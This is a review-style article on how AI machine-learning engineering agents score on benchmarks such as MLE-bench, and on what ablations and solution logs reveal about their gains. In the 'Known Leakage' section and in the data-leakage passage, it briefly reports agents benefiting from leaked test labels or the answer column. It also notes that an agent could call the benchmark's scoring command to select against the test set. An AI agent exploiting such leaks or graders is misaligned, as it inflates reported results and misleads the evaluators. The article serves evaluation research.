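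There seem to be no public scores for newer models on Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. The version of their paper published at NeurIPS in late 2025 still has 9.3% for gemini-exp-1206 as its headline result, and the score files behind their public leaderboard last changed around May 2025. In June 2026 a Stanford catalogue of benchmark results still listed seven agents for the benchmark. The catalogue identifies them only by codes, but their mean scores match those of the five models and the two idea-assisted versions of GPT-4o in the original paper. All five models date from January 2025 or earlier, and models have improved a great deal since, so the results are weak evidence of what a current agent would submit.

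Gains are also uneven beyond these seven tasks and the older models. *DeltaML-Bench* (2026) asks agents, including some running GPT-5, to improve on published baselines in 48 tasks from real research repositories. GPT-5's average improvement was 10.3% with one scaffold (the software around the model) and 2.6% with another. The five highest-scoring tasks account for 58.0% to 97.8% of the total improvement, depending on the combination of model and scaffold, compared with about 10% if the gains were spread evenly. In six of the eight combinations, the median task shows no improvement.

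## Which models and techniques appear in MLE-bench solution logs

MLE-bench, unlike MLRC-Bench, has a series of public results from 2024 into 2026. Chan and colleagues reported the first ones in October 2024. Their best agent, o1-preview in a scaffold called AIDE, won a medal in 16.9% of its attempts. AIDE keeps a tree of candidate programs and repeatedly prompts the model to fix or improve one of them until the 24-hour limit. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE but only 0.8% with MLAB, the scaffold that Zhang and colleagues later used. MLAB sometimes ended its runs within minutes.

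Chan and colleagues concluded that agents could score well where well-known approaches were enough. Consistent with this, GPT-4o won medals at about the same rate on a machine with no graphics processor (9.1%) as on the standard machine with one (8.7%). Large neural networks train very slowly without a graphics processor, so its medals probably didn't depend much on training them. When o1-preview gets eight tries at each competition and a medal on any try counts, its medal rate rises to 34.1%, with no change in the methods it knows.

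Medal rates have risen steeply since. The table gives them as a percentage of attempts for selected entries on OpenAI's public leaderboard as of mid-February 2026. The low, medium and high columns group the competitions by how long Chan and colleagues thought an experienced engineer would need to write a sensible solution: under 2 hours (22 competitions), 2 to 10 hours (38) and more than 10 hours (15).

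| Agent | Language model | Date | Low | Medium | High | All | Known leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | GPT-4o | Oct 2024 | 18.6 | 3.1 | 8.2 | 8.6 | – |
| AIDE | o1-preview | Oct 2024 | 35.9 | 8.5 | 11.7 | 17.1 | – |
| AIRA-dojo | o3 | May 2025 | 55.0 | 22.0 | 21.7 | 31.6 | – |
| ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | Dec 2025 | 75.8 | 50.9 | 42.2 | 56.4 | – |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Feb 2026 | 80.3 | 57.9 | 42.2 | 61.3 | – |
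| LoongFlow | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Feb 2026 | 77.3 | 63.2 | 40.0 | 62.7 | ✓ |
| Disarray | four models from three companies | Feb 2026 | 90.9 | 72.8 | 71.1 | 77.8 | ✓ |

The leaderboard rows aren't strictly comparable, because MLEvolve ran for 12 hours and the others here ran for 24, and OpenAI recommends a standard machine but doesn't require it. The leaderboard also has no column for what the winning programs contain, so finding out means reading the logs.

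### Eleven thousand runs, five drafts each

The largest attempt to do so is *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, mostly at Meta, collected about 11,000 runs on all 75 competitions. They used six language models (o3, two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss, Llama 4 Maverick, Devstral and Meta's own CWM) in two scaffolds, AIDE and Meta's AIRA, both of which search a tree of programs. The runs took 264,000 GPU hours and produced about 1.2 million candidate programs, roughly 110 per run.

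They looked only at the first drafts from each run, at most five, which an agent writes before it starts improving anything. They labeled each draft by its broad approach, such as a convolutional network (which scans an image with small learned filters), a transformer (the design behind language models) or decision trees. They also labeled it by model family, so a draft with EfficientNet-B4, one size of a well-known image network, counted as EfficientNet. They don't explain who or what assigned the labels, or how often the labels were wrong.

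By design, the labels leave out data preparation, feature engineering and validation. They also don't cover learning rates or loss functions, and they cover ensembling only through a "hybrid" label for drafts that combine several approaches. The counts therefore come from fewer than one in twenty of an agent's programs and describe what it planned to train at the start of a run. The program it submitted may have been quite different.

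The published breakdown covers the 22 low-complexity competitions, with o3 as the language model.

| | AIDE | AIRA (greedy version) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common approaches | boosted decision trees and convolutional networks, 70% of drafts | convolutional networks, transformers, boosted decision trees and hybrids, 68% of drafts |
| Number of model families that make up 43% of drafts | 2 (LightGBM and EfficientNet) | 9 |
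| Image classification | EfficientNet in almost 40%; EfficientNet, ResNet and LightGBM together in 75% | EfficientNet, ConvNeXt and ViT together in 38% |

Boosted decision trees are a series of small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and LightGBM is a popular library for building them. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network from 2022, and ViT is an image transformer from 2020. All the model families in the table are known methods, and a competent Kaggle entrant would think of most of them within the first hour.

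Some of these models and techniques are newer than the competitions, and Chan and colleagues noted that this gives agents an advantage over the original entrants. In a contest more than ten years old on detecting insults in online comments, AIRA agents beat the best human entry.

### Variety and medals

Audran-Reiss and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether agents with more varied drafts do better. They measured variety by Shannon entropy,

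H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of drafts that use approach *i*. An agent that always uses the same approach scores 0. One that splits its drafts evenly between two approaches scores 1, and an even split among four gives 2.

Agents with higher entropy won more medals, but the agents fell into two clusters, with o3 and the two gpt-oss models in the stronger one and the other three in the weaker one. A stronger model probably knows more approaches and writes working code more often, so it could produce more varied drafts and win more medals without the variety causing the wins.

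Entropy is also a slightly odd measure here. If the researchers pooled the drafts from all 75 competitions, as their description suggests, an agent that always uses decision trees for tables and convolutional networks for images would score about 1, even though it never tried two approaches on the same problem. The researchers also counted the different architectures in each run's first five drafts, which avoids this problem. That count averaged 3.5 for the stronger cluster and 2.8 for the weaker one.

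One experiment tested for cause and effect by changing the variety of solutions directly. It compared two versions of AIRA, both using DeepSeek R1, on the 22 low-complexity competitions, with ten runs each. AIRA normally encourages variety by showing the model its earlier drafts, asking for a different solution each time, and requesting a minimal first draft, two moderately complex ones and two advanced ones. The low-variety version dropped the request for difference and the complexity steps, and used the earlier drafts to ask for similar ideas.

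As intended, the change raised the share of competitions with no more than two architectures among the first five drafts from 40% to 70%. The medal rate fell by 6.9 percentage points for one version of AIRA and 8.4 for the other, which is about 15 and 18 fewer medals over 220 runs each.

About half of the loss came from two competitions on text normalization, which means converting text such as "3 km" to "three kilometres". The low-variety agents repeatedly tried to train T5, a text-to-text transformer, and ran out of time. The normal agents sometimes made the same mistake, but they had other drafts to fall back on. The share of runs with a valid submission fell from 98% to 92% in one version and 90% in the other. Audran-Reiss and colleagues conclude that variety helps partly because it makes an agent more likely to attempt something it can build. This gain comes from having another known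 method available when the preferred one fails.

The other half is harder to interpret, because the low-variety prompt also removed the request for advanced solutions. Elsewhere in the same paper, agents that spent more time on each working solution won more medals, which the researchers take as a sign that complex solutions do better. An agent not asked for advanced solutions might therefore win fewer medals even if its drafts were just as varied. The researchers acknowledge that changing a prompt can have side effects that are hard to track. A prompt that kept the complexity steps and removed only the request for different drafts would have separated the effect of variety from that of complexity.

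They also tried to vary the drafts by changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a language model's word choices are. This didn't change the medal rate. They don't report whether it changed the number of architectures, so the result is weak evidence either way.

### No link in FML-bench

Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) got a different answer in *FML-bench*, which tested six agents on 18 research tasks, such as training with few labels, making a model forget data, or defending it against poisoned training examples. Each task has a working baseline from a public code repository. All six agents used GPT-5.4 and shared the same code editor and machinery for running experiments, so they differed only in how they chose what to try next. Each agent had 100 steps and three runs per task, for 324 runs in total. The agents saw only validation scores.

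Zou and colleagues measured variety from the code itself. After every valid step, they passed the whole program through GraphCodeBERT, a model that turns code into a list of numbers so that programs with similar structure end up close together. They grouped nearby programs into clusters and divided the number of clusters by the number of valid steps. Agents averaged about three to seven clusters per run.

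The rank correlation between this measure and the final improvement on the test set was essentially zero (+0.012, *p* = 0.82). OpenEvolve, the agent with the most clusters, stayed closest to the baseline and finished fourth of six. Agents that beat the baseline early tended to finish higher (−0.291 between the step of first improvement and the result). Agents also did slightly better if they moved further from the baseline (+0.115) and if they kept to a few directions of change (−0.140 for the number of directions).

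These two weaker links are unreliable. Zou and colleagues tested twelve measures, and twelve independent tests have a 46% chance of producing at least one result below *p* = 0.05 by luck. Both links also lose significance when the tasks are split into two halves.

The null result for variety comes from correlations that pool all 18 tasks, and the tasks differ greatly in how much an agent can gain. On the unlearning task, every agent averaged an improvement of at least 0.79 on the paper's scale, while on one image task no agent averaged more than 0.014. The ranking of the 324 runs therefore depends mostly on the task, and this could easily hide a modest effect of variety within each task.

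### How both results could hold

The two groups measured different things. If an agent replaces an EfficientNet with a ViT by changing one model name in a library call, Audran-Reiss and colleagues count a new architecture. Zou and colleagues would probably count one cluster, because GraphCodeBERT would represent the two programs almost identically. An agent that rewrites its data loading might start a new cluster without any new idea about the model. One measure also covers only the first five drafts, while the other covers the whole run. An agent could therefore do well on both measures by starting with varied drafts and then steadily developing the best one.

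The tasks probably matter even more. A Kaggle entrant starts from nothing and has to pick a model, so a bad choice can mean no submission at all. In FML-bench, the agent starts with a working baseline, and several tasks fix much of the design. The few-shot task, for example, uses image features that a fixed network has already extracted. A backup architecture is less useful when the agent can't change much of the design, and an agent whose ideas all fail still matches the baseline.

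Another possible explanation is the language model. DeepSeek R1, an early 2025 model, often failed to turn its ideas into working code, and Audran-Reiss and colleagues expected variety to matter less as protection against such failures once models could write better code. GPT-5.4 is a much stronger programmer. Repeating the low-variety experiment with a current model would be an easy test of this explanation, but nobody seems to have published one.

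These explanations are compatible. The evidence supports, at most, the conclusion that varied first drafts helped 2025 agents win Kaggle medals, partly by letting them avoid dead ends. Later work sometimes states this more broadly. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which introduces an agent for generating research ideas, cites the 2025 study for the claim that diversity "predicts" performance on MLE-bench. It runs its own experiments partly on a "Lite" version of FML-bench.

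### What a count can't show

Even a perfect count of techniques would not show how much each one adds to the results. In the low-variety logs for text normalization, for example, T5 would be near the top of a count of models, but it contributed nothing because its programs never finished.

A technique that appears in only one program can also matter more than one that appears in all of them. Suppose that a hundred medal-winning image programs all use EfficientNet and flip some training photographs left to right. One of them also corrects a mislabelled class, which lifts it from a bronze medal to gold. The counts would be 100 for EfficientNet, 100 for flipping and 1 for the correction, and they would not show where that program's extra gain came from. Flipping might not help at all on this dataset, and the only way to find out would be to train the same program without it.

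This problem is worse on MLE-bench than it might be elsewhere because the margins are small. Audran-Reiss and colleagues found that in about 30% of the competitions, and around half of the low-complexity ones, the best score is less than 3% better than the bronze threshold. When an agent gets most of its score from a standard network, the last percent can decide whether it wins a medal. That last percent may come from tuning or ensembling, and the architecture labels would be identical in both cases.

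Counting names also misses new algorithms, because a draft that altered EfficientNet in some original way would still be counted as EfficientNet. The dominance of familiar names in the logs is therefore good evidence that agents start from known methods, but much weaker evidence that they add nothing of their own. Only an ablation can show the size of each contribution.

The counts are also limited to AIDE and AIRA. The best AIRA entry on the leaderboard has a medal rate of 31.6%, about half that of MLEvolve. Nobody seems to have published similar counts for the top agents.

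### Remembered solutions

An agent's language model may have seen the winning methods or even the correct test labels during training, which can also raise the agent's score. All of the competitions are public, and winners often post their methods. Chan and colleagues also had to build many of the test sets from Kaggle's public training data, because Kaggle often withholds the originals. In an early test, the base model of GPT-4 could continue several rows of the dataset from Kaggle's Titanic competition after seeing the first few.

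An agent that recalls a competition's winning approach is still using a known method, but its medal is weaker evidence of skill. Recalling which method won takes much less skill than choosing a suitable one for an unfamiliar problem.

Chan and colleagues ran three checks:

- **Familiarity.** They measured how probable GPT-4o's base model found the text of each competition page and its five most popular discussion posts, since models tend to assign higher probability to text they trained on. Familiarity had no correlation with the agent's score.
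- **Disguise.** They rewrote all 75 descriptions to remove the competition's name and any mention of Kaggle. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the disguised versions and 8.5% with the originals.
- **Copying.** Their similarity check found no plagiarism in the medal-winning programs.

The results are reassuring about GPT-4o, but both checks have limits. The margins of error in the second check are wide enough to allow for a true loss of two points, almost a quarter of the score. That check also disguised only the competition descriptions, not the data, and column names or image types may be enough for the model to recognize a famous competition. The first check could miss an effect if the most discussed competitions are also harder.

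GPT-4o won few medals, and no one has publicly repeated the familiarity and disguise tests on the models behind the 2026 scores. Chan and colleagues don't guarantee that their findings hold for later models. In slides from 2025, they write that they haven't been able to show any effect of contamination but that it is "still a worry".

Recent competitions offer an indirect check on whether memory helps agents, since models have had less chance to read about them. Audran-Reiss and colleagues report that performance drops sharply on competitions after 2022, where their agents won no medal in most cases. Memory of older competitions could explain the drop, but so could newer competitions being harder, or their human entrants already having the modern tools that give agents an edge in older ones. The data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

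### The "Known Leakage" column

Two of the highest entries in the leaderboard table have a tick under "Known Leakage". According to the column's footnote, some tasks are "partially exploitable", and for entries after 24 April 2025 OpenAI adds a tick when an agent's developers note that it uses leaked test labels. A dash therefore means only that the developers made no such disclosure, not that OpenAI checked the agent and found no leakage. The column gives no information about leakage in the 2024 entries.

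OpenAI lists four competitions in which the files given to the agent reveal test answers. In one, the task is to predict whether a request for a free pizza on an internet forum succeeded, and the files include a field with the name of the person who gave the pizza. This field predicts the outcome perfectly, and any decent program for tabular data would pick it up by itself, so an agent can benefit without cheating on purpose. The other three competitions involve gesture recognition, smartphone positioning and finding structures in kidney images.

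Four of the 75 competitions amount to 5.3 points of the medal rate, much less than Disarray's 16-point lead over MLEvolve. Leakage could still explain more than 5.3 points, because the benchmark's software includes a command that scores a submission against the test answers. An agent allowed to call it during a run could select for the test set on every competition. It is unclear from the footnote which kind of leakage a tick refers to. Disarray's code isn't public, so outsiders can't work out how much of its 77.8% depends on test information. MLEvolve's code is public, which makes its 61.3% a safer figure for what agents could do in early 2026, although that result could also depend partly on leaked answers.

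### The hardest competitions

Chan and colleagues end the same 2025 slides by saying that agents are "not yet solving the hardest competitions requiring novel research". Judging by the leaderboard, this now seems out of date. In October 2024 o1-preview won medals in 11.7% of its attempts at the high-complexity competitions, and by February 2026 ML-Master 2.0 and MLEvolve each won medals in 42.2% (19 of 45 attempts).

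However, the complexity label is an estimate of working hours. A competition with a standard method can take an engineer more than ten hours because the data are huge and awkward. The label also doesn't track difficulty for agents very well, since o1-preview won medals more often on the high-complexity competitions than on the medium ones (11.7% against 8.5%). One possible reason is that bronze goes to the top 40% in contests with fewer than 250 teams, so a medal can be easier to get in a small, specialised contest. Winning a medal also doesn't mean solving the underlying problem. For example, a bronze in the Vesuvius Challenge, a high-complexity task that asks entrants to find ink in scans of ancient scrolls, could still leave most of the text unreadable.

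The sharp rise shows that agents can now handle long and complicated competitions, and the 2025 remark is out of date if "hardest" means the competitions that take the most work. The rise is weak evidence that agents can do novel research, because nobody has shown that the medal-winning programs in these 15 competitions contain new methods.

*MLS-Bench* (2026) comes closer to testing that part of the remark. It gives agents strong implementations by human experts and asks for a better method. Agents generally failed to match the human versions. They were better at tuning parameters, applying known techniques and polishing existing code than at proposing and validating new methods, and this gap was widest for the weaker models. Without a limit on computing budget, agents often raised their scores by submitting a larger model.

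## Removing components one at a time in MLE-bench agents

Several groups have run ablations on MLE-bench agents since 2025. These can show how much a component contributes to an agent's results, which a count of techniques in logs can't. A component's measured contribution depends on which other components are in place, so the numbers need careful interpretation.

### Dividing a gain of four points

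In a constructed example, a baseline classifier gets 70% of the test examples right. It gets 73% with tuning alone, 72% with ensembling alone, and 74% with both. The total gain is 4 points rather than 3 + 2 = 5 because tuning and ensembling correct some of the same mistakes.

There are several reasonable ways to work out how many of the 4 points belong to tuning:

| Rule | Tuning | Ensembling | Sum |
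|---|---|---|---|
| Add each one alone to the baseline | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Remove each one alone from the full solution | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Tune first, then ensemble | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Ensemble first, then tune | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Average over both orders (Shapley value) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |

Tuning accounts for 75% of the gain if it is added first and 50% if it is added second, so a single percentage for tuning means little without the rule used to calculate it. The last row uses a method that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing winnings among a group of players. It averages how much each component adds across every possible order, which for tuning gives (3 + 2) / 2 = 2.5. Shapley values are a sensible default because they always sum to the whole gain, but they don't suit every purpose. Someone who already has an ensemble, for example, should expect tuning to add 2 points, not the average of 2.5.

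Most ablation studies use the second rule, which leaves 1 of the 4 points unassigned here. The rule can also assign too many points. Suppose a new loss leaves the score at 70% at the default learning rate, a lower learning rate alone raises it to 71%, and the two together raise it to 74%. Removing the loss lowers the score by 3 points and restoring the default learning rate lowers it by 4, which adds up to 7 points for a 4-point gain. New algorithms often need their own hyperparameter settings, so this case is probably common.

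Measuring results in medals distorts the sums further. If bronze in the first example required 73.5%, neither technique alone would win it. Removing either one from the full solution would lose the medal, and adding either one to the baseline would appear to have no benefit.

The compute needed for Shapley values also grows quickly with the number of components. Dividing a gain among tuning, known methods, ensembling and new algorithms takes 16 versions of the agent. Running each version ten times on the 22 low-complexity competitions (MLE-bench Lite) would take 84,480 GPU hours at 24 hours a run. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

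Researchers can remove a component from the finished program and retrain the program without it, or they can remove a tool or instruction from the agent and start a new run. Most published ablations on MLE-bench do the latter. Removing a tool can understate what the technique adds to the program, because the agent may reach the same result in another way.

### How MLE-STAR builds a solution

The agent that Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025) describe in *MLE-STAR* runs ablations on its own programs while it works. Its developers, at Google Cloud and the South Korean university KAIST, wanted an agent that improves one part of a program at a time instead of rewriting everything at each step. A run goes like this:

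1. The language model uses Google Search to find four recent models suited to the competition, each with a short piece of example code. It writes a simple program around each model, without ensembling or hyperparameter optimization, and scores it on validation data.
2. It starts from the best of these programs and adds the next best by averaging their predictions. It stops when an addition lowers the validation score.
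3. It writes a script that disables or alters two or three parts of the current program and prints the validation score of each version. From the results it picks the block of code that matters most, with a preference for blocks it hasn't yet worked on.
4. It tries four plans for improving that block, leaves the rest of the program alone, and keeps the best version if it beats the current one. Steps 3 and 4 happen four times.
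5. It takes two solutions produced in parallel, proposes a way to combine them, looks at the validation score and proposes another way, for five rounds.

Nam and colleagues print the output of one of these internal ablations, on Spaceship Titanic, a Kaggle practice competition to predict which passengers of a damaged spaceship ended up in another dimension. The full program, built on LightGBM, got 81.96% of the validation passengers right. Accuracy fell to 81.02% without rescaling the numeric columns, and to 78.86% without one-hot encoding, which turns a category such as home planet into yes-or-no columns. It stayed at 81.96% without imputation, which fills in missing values.

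According to the log, LightGBM used 26 columns in the full program and 7 in the version without one-hot encoding, so that version seems to have lost the categorical information entirely. Its drop in accuracy is therefore little evidence about how best to encode that information, although the language model's summary names one-hot encoding as the most important of the three components. The script probably never switched imputation off, because the result matches the full program's to the last printed digit and LightGBM reports the same number of internal bins for both. Rescaling should hardly matter to decision trees, since they depend on the order of the values in a column. The accuracies fit a validation set of 1,391 passengers, so the difference in the rescaling test is 13 people, which is quite possibly noise.

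None of this harms the agent much, since it only needs a rough idea of where to work next. In this competition it then worked on the cabin codes. Its plans included splitting them into deck and side, combining the two, and grouping cabin numbers into ranges. These are all standard ways to prepare tabular data, so they count as known methods.

MLE-STAR tends to avoid heavy tuning partly because of its instructions. Its developers ask for plans that are "novel and effective" and warn against plans that take too long, with a very large hyperparameter search as the example.

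### What the final ensemble added

Nam and colleagues tested the last step by replacing it with simpler alternatives. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small Google model, and ran each version three times on every MLE-bench Lite competition, for 66 attempts per row below. The medal counts in the last column follow from the percentages.

| Agent | Valid submission | Gold | Any medal | Medals in 66 attempts |
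|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 78.8% | 12.1% | 25.8% | 17 |
| MLE-STAR, no final ensemble | 95.5% | 25.8% | 37.9% | 25 |
| MLE-STAR, solution with the best validation score | 95.5% | 28.8% | 42.4% | 28 |
| MLE-STAR, simple average | 95.5% | 25.8% | 43.9% | 29 |
| MLE-STAR, its own ensemble strategy | 95.5% | 30.3% | 43.9% | 29 |

The final step adds 6 percentage points to the medal rate, or four medals. Three of the four come from choosing the solution with the better validation score, without combining any solutions. Averaging adds the fourth. The agent's own strategies win no more medals than averaging, but they turn three lesser medals into gold. Each medal rate has a standard error of about 6 points, so even the full difference could be due to chance.

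The 6 points also don't capture all of ensembling's contribution, because the version without a final ensemble can still average the retrieved models in step 2 and work on ensembling code during refinement. An ablation that banned averaging everywhere would probably show a larger drop.

Other differences are larger. Even without its final ensemble, MLE-STAR won eight more medals than AIDE with the same language model. Part of this gap comes from making valid submissions more often. If AIDE had made as many valid submissions as MLE-STAR and still won medals with the same share of them, it would have had about 21 medals, so validity might explain roughly half of the gap. Nam and colleagues credit much of the advantage to newer models. On image classification, AIDE mostly chose ResNet and had a medal rate of 26%, while MLE-STAR mostly used EfficientNet and ViT and had a rate of 37%. But the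 two agents differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't separate the effect of web search from that of the rest of the design.

Replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same scaffold raised the medal rate from 43.9% to 63.6%, a gain more than three times as large as that from the final ensemble.

### Operators and search policy in AIRA-dojo

AIDE and similar agents have two main parts, operators and a search policy. The operators are the prompts that make the language model write a new program, repair a broken one, improve a working one or merge two. The search policy decides which existing program to work on next. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) introduces AIRA-dojo, the software behind Meta's AIRA agents, and uses it to test the two parts independently on MLE-bench Lite.

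The study compared three search policies. Greedy search, which AIDE uses, always works on the program with the highest validation score. Monte Carlo tree search sometimes goes back to a weaker branch in case it leads to a better program. Evolutionary search keeps a population of programs, changes or merges the fitter ones, and drops the worst.

With AIDE's own operators, the policy made hardly any difference. Toledo and colleagues tried tree search with three levels of exploration, as well as evolutionary search, and medal rates barely moved. Removing AIDE's memory, a running summary of earlier attempts that goes into each prompt, changed almost nothing either. The operators mattered more:

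| Change | Language model | Medal rate before | Medal rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE's operators replaced by AIRA's, greedy search | DeepSeek R1 | 39.8% | 45.5% |
| Greedy search replaced by tree search, AIRA's operators | DeepSeek R1 | 45.5% | about 47% |
| AIDE moved from its original set-up into AIRA-dojo | o1-preview | 35.2% | 45.9% |
| More reasoning effort and better infrastructure, AIRA's operators | o3 | 47.7% | 55.0% |

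The biggest change in the table, 10.7 points, comes from running the same agent with the same language model in a different hardware and software environment. AIRA-dojo gives each agent an H200, a high-end graphics processor, and limits each program to four hours instead of the original nine. Toledo and colleagues don't separate the effects of hardware and software. The infrastructure work for the o3 rerun included a faster file system and stored copies of pretrained models, so agents no longer failed when a download service refused their requests. A study that credits an agent's whole improvement to its method would wrongly include the effects of these changes.

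The operator change has three parts. AIRA's operators prompt the model to try simple ideas first and more advanced ones later, show it only its attempts from the same branching point, and encourage longer reasoning, which about doubled the amount of text it produced. Toledo and colleagues tested the three together. The low-variety experiment by Audran-Reiss and colleagues, which removed or reversed the first two, lowered the score by more points than the whole operator upgrade had raised it, so those two may account for most of the upgrade's gain.

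AIRA's prompts also explicitly suggest tuning and ensembling. For a small improvement, they suggest a new feature, a data augmentation trick or a hyperparameter change; for a moderate one, tuning or a small ensemble; and for a large one, stacking (training a further model on the predictions of the others), fine-tuning specialised pretrained models or an exhaustive hyperparameter search. Some of the 5.7 points may therefore come from the prompts' suggestions to tune and ensemble. Rerunning the agent without those suggestions would test this and take much less compute than the original experiments.

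### Selection among noisy candidates

An agent that tries a hundred programs will find one with a high validation score even if all hundred are equally good. Suppose, in another constructed example, that each has a true accuracy of 80% and the validation set has 1,000 examples. Chance alone then gives each score a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 1.3 points.

The highest of a hundred independent scores is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at roughly 83.2%. The agent picks that program and records a gain of 3.2 points, but the program still scores 80% on new data. Real candidates resemble each other and are scored on the same examples, so their scores are correlated and the false gain is smaller. With a correlation of 0.75, it would be about 1.6 points.

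MLE-bench keeps the test set hidden, so this kind of luck doesn't raise an agent's final score on average. It does raise validation scores in the trajectories, most of all for tuning, which usually involves the most attempts. A researcher who adds up the rises in validation score from the logs will therefore tend to give tuning too much credit. Nam and colleagues' curve of steady improvement during refinement has the same weakness because it uses validation scores.

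Toledo and colleagues measured how much the gap between validation and test scores lowers the medal rate. They recorded the test score of every program in each search without showing it to the agent. Choosing the final program by its test score instead of its validation score raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 points, depending on the agent. When the test score also guided the search, the total gain over the normal procedure was 9.4 points for tree search, 12.4 for evolutionary search, 15 for AIRA's greedy search and 16.6 for AIDE. For tree search and evolutionary search, nearly all of the gain came from the final choice.

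These figures probably overstate what better validation could recover, because a program picked for its test score also benefits from luck on the test set. Still, the loss is larger than the effect of the new operators, so some agents evidently produce medal-winning programs and then submit different ones. In the same experiments, counting the best of the three programs with the highest validation scores improved performance by about 10%.

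Longer runs widen the gap between validation scores and real results. Over 24 hours, the medal rate implied by AIDE's validation scores kept rising, while its real medal rate levelled off and then fell slightly. In 90-hour runs, the medal rate of AIRA's greedy agent peaked at about 53% and then declined.

Data leakage, as well as chance, can make validation scores misleading. When Nam and colleagues switched off MLE-STAR's data leakage check, the agent built a feature from the answer column in Spaceship Titanic. Validation accuracy rose from 81.9% to 86.8%, but test accuracy fell from 80.3% to 73.4%. More validation data wouldn't have helped, because the feature relied on answers that a real test set doesn't include.

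Toledo and colleagues resampled their results and found that noise can also change the ranking of agents considerably when each has only a few runs per competition. They recommend at least 10 runs and preferably 20. The minimum in MLE-bench's guidance is three, which is the number MLE-STAR's ensemble ablation used.

### Repeated attempts, retrieval and extra agents

*Investigating Component Contributions in Multi-Agent ML Systems*, an anonymous manuscript submitted to ICML in 2026, covers more components than any of the work above. It tests one configurable agent on all 75 MLE-bench competitions and on 25 others that were still open on Kaggle, 13 with a deadline and 12 permanent. Every version used the language model DeepSeek V3.2 and ran three times on each competition. The starting version writes a program, runs it and revises it based on the result, for up to ten rounds. It can also look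 up documentation and similar solutions.

| Change to the starting version | Score on MLE-bench | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | |
| One round instead of ten | 18.7 | −33.7 |
| No retrieval | 41.2 | −11.2 |
| Three specialised agents instead of one | 44.1 | −8.3 |
| A structured log of past experiments | 53.8 | +1.4 |
| A written plan before coding | 53.1 | +0.7 |

The manuscript is inconsistent about whether the MLE-bench score is a medal rate or a leaderboard percentile, so its absolute numbers are hard to compare with other results. On the open competitions, where the score is a percentile, the effects were about the same size. The MLE-bench score was 38.4 after three rounds and 45.6 after five, so later rounds added less and less.

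The 33.7 points for repeated attempts show only that agents need feedback, not how much tuning helps. An agent with one round can't fix a crash, while an agent with ten can debug, change models, adjust settings and average predictions, and the researchers didn't sort these revisions by type. On the open competitions, the agent's feedback can include leaderboard scores, and its final result is also a place on the public leaderboard. Some of the gain there could come from selecting a lucky attempt, although with only ten attempts this effect would be small.

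Retrieval comes closest to one of the four sources, known methods, because it gives the agent similar solutions. Its 11.2-point effect covers only methods the agent looks up, not the many the language model already remembers from training. Some of that effect may come from finding solutions to the same competition the agent is working on. The researchers couldn't test retrieval on the open competitions because those have no public solutions yet.

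The manuscript includes every combination of the three added features (extra agents, log and plan), so their Shapley values can be calculated from its tables. The values are about −8.95 for the extra agents, +0.10 for the log and −0.45 for the plan, which add up to the −9.3 of the version with all three. The log raises the score by 1.4 points if it is added first and lowers it by 1.7 if it is added last. A study that tested only one of those orders would have reported a small benefit or a small harm, depending on the order.

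Even these effects may be too small to trust. The tables list a version with all three features, which scored 43.1, and a version with "all components", which scored 38.7. The descriptions of the two seem to match. If they are the same agent, chance can change a score by 4.4 points, far more than the log or the plan did. If they differ, the manuscript doesn't explain how.

### Written advice from past winners

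Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, kept the agent fixed and varied the advice it received. Agents that search the web while they work, as MLE-STAR does, can find the winners' write-ups of the same competition. To avoid this, the researchers collected 160 Kaggle competitions, set 12 aside as targets, and had a separate agent read the winning solutions and write-ups of the other 148. The researchers excluded any source competition that a target could have influenced, such as a later edition of the same contest.

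The separate agent wrote three kinds of advice. Domain advice summarizes good practice for a type of problem, competition advice describes what won one particular contest, and improvement advice pairs a problem met during development with its fix. The agent under test ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 12 hours per run and six runs per competition.

| Advice | Normalised test score | Reasoning tokens per task |
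|---|---|---|
| None | 0.302 | 20,400 |
| Domain only | 0.595 | 77,900 |
| Competition only | 0.608 | 77,800 |
| Improvement only | 0.611 | 74,400 |
| All three, in the prompt | 0.673 | 66,600 |
| All three, mostly opened on request | 0.676 | 68,100 |

The scale for each task runs from the worst to the best score among runs with no advice or all three kinds. Jin and colleagues' main result, a 123.9% improvement, is on this scale and can correspond to a small change in the original metric.

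Jin and colleagues call the three kinds complementary, but the table mainly shows how much they overlap. Each kind alone achieves about 80% of the gain from all three together, so the separate gains add up to well over twice the combined gain. Calculating Shapley values would also require results for the three pairs, which the experiment doesn't include.

Any kind of advice also made the agent work longer and write more than three times as many reasoning tokens, so some of the gain may come from the extra effort rather than the content of the advice. A control run with irrelevant text of the same length would have tested this. When the agent could open most of the advice on request, only 19 of 72 runs opened any, yet the score was as high as with everything in the prompt. The agent always saw the domain advice and a short description of each other item, which may have been enough.

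One of the 12 targets, forecasting the electricity use and production of Estonian customers with solar panels, gives an example of useful advice. Recent electricity readings and customer data arrive two days late in this competition. In one run without advice, the agent's program used more recent data than it would have for real predictions. Its average error was 29 on validation data and 234 on the test. Another run, with advice about delayed data and about validating under realistic conditions, had an average error of 32 on validation and 57 on the test. Its program also predicted production per unit of solar capacity. Nobody tested the changes separately, but avoiding the data error probably accounts for much of the difference in test error.

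The advice consists of known methods and good practice from earlier contests, so the experiment measures how much an agent gains from other people's experience. The gain was much larger and more consistent than when Zhang and colleagues gave human ideas to GPT-4o on research competitions. The difference could be due to the newer language model or to the tasks, since advice about validation is more useful in a Kaggle contest than on an open research problem.

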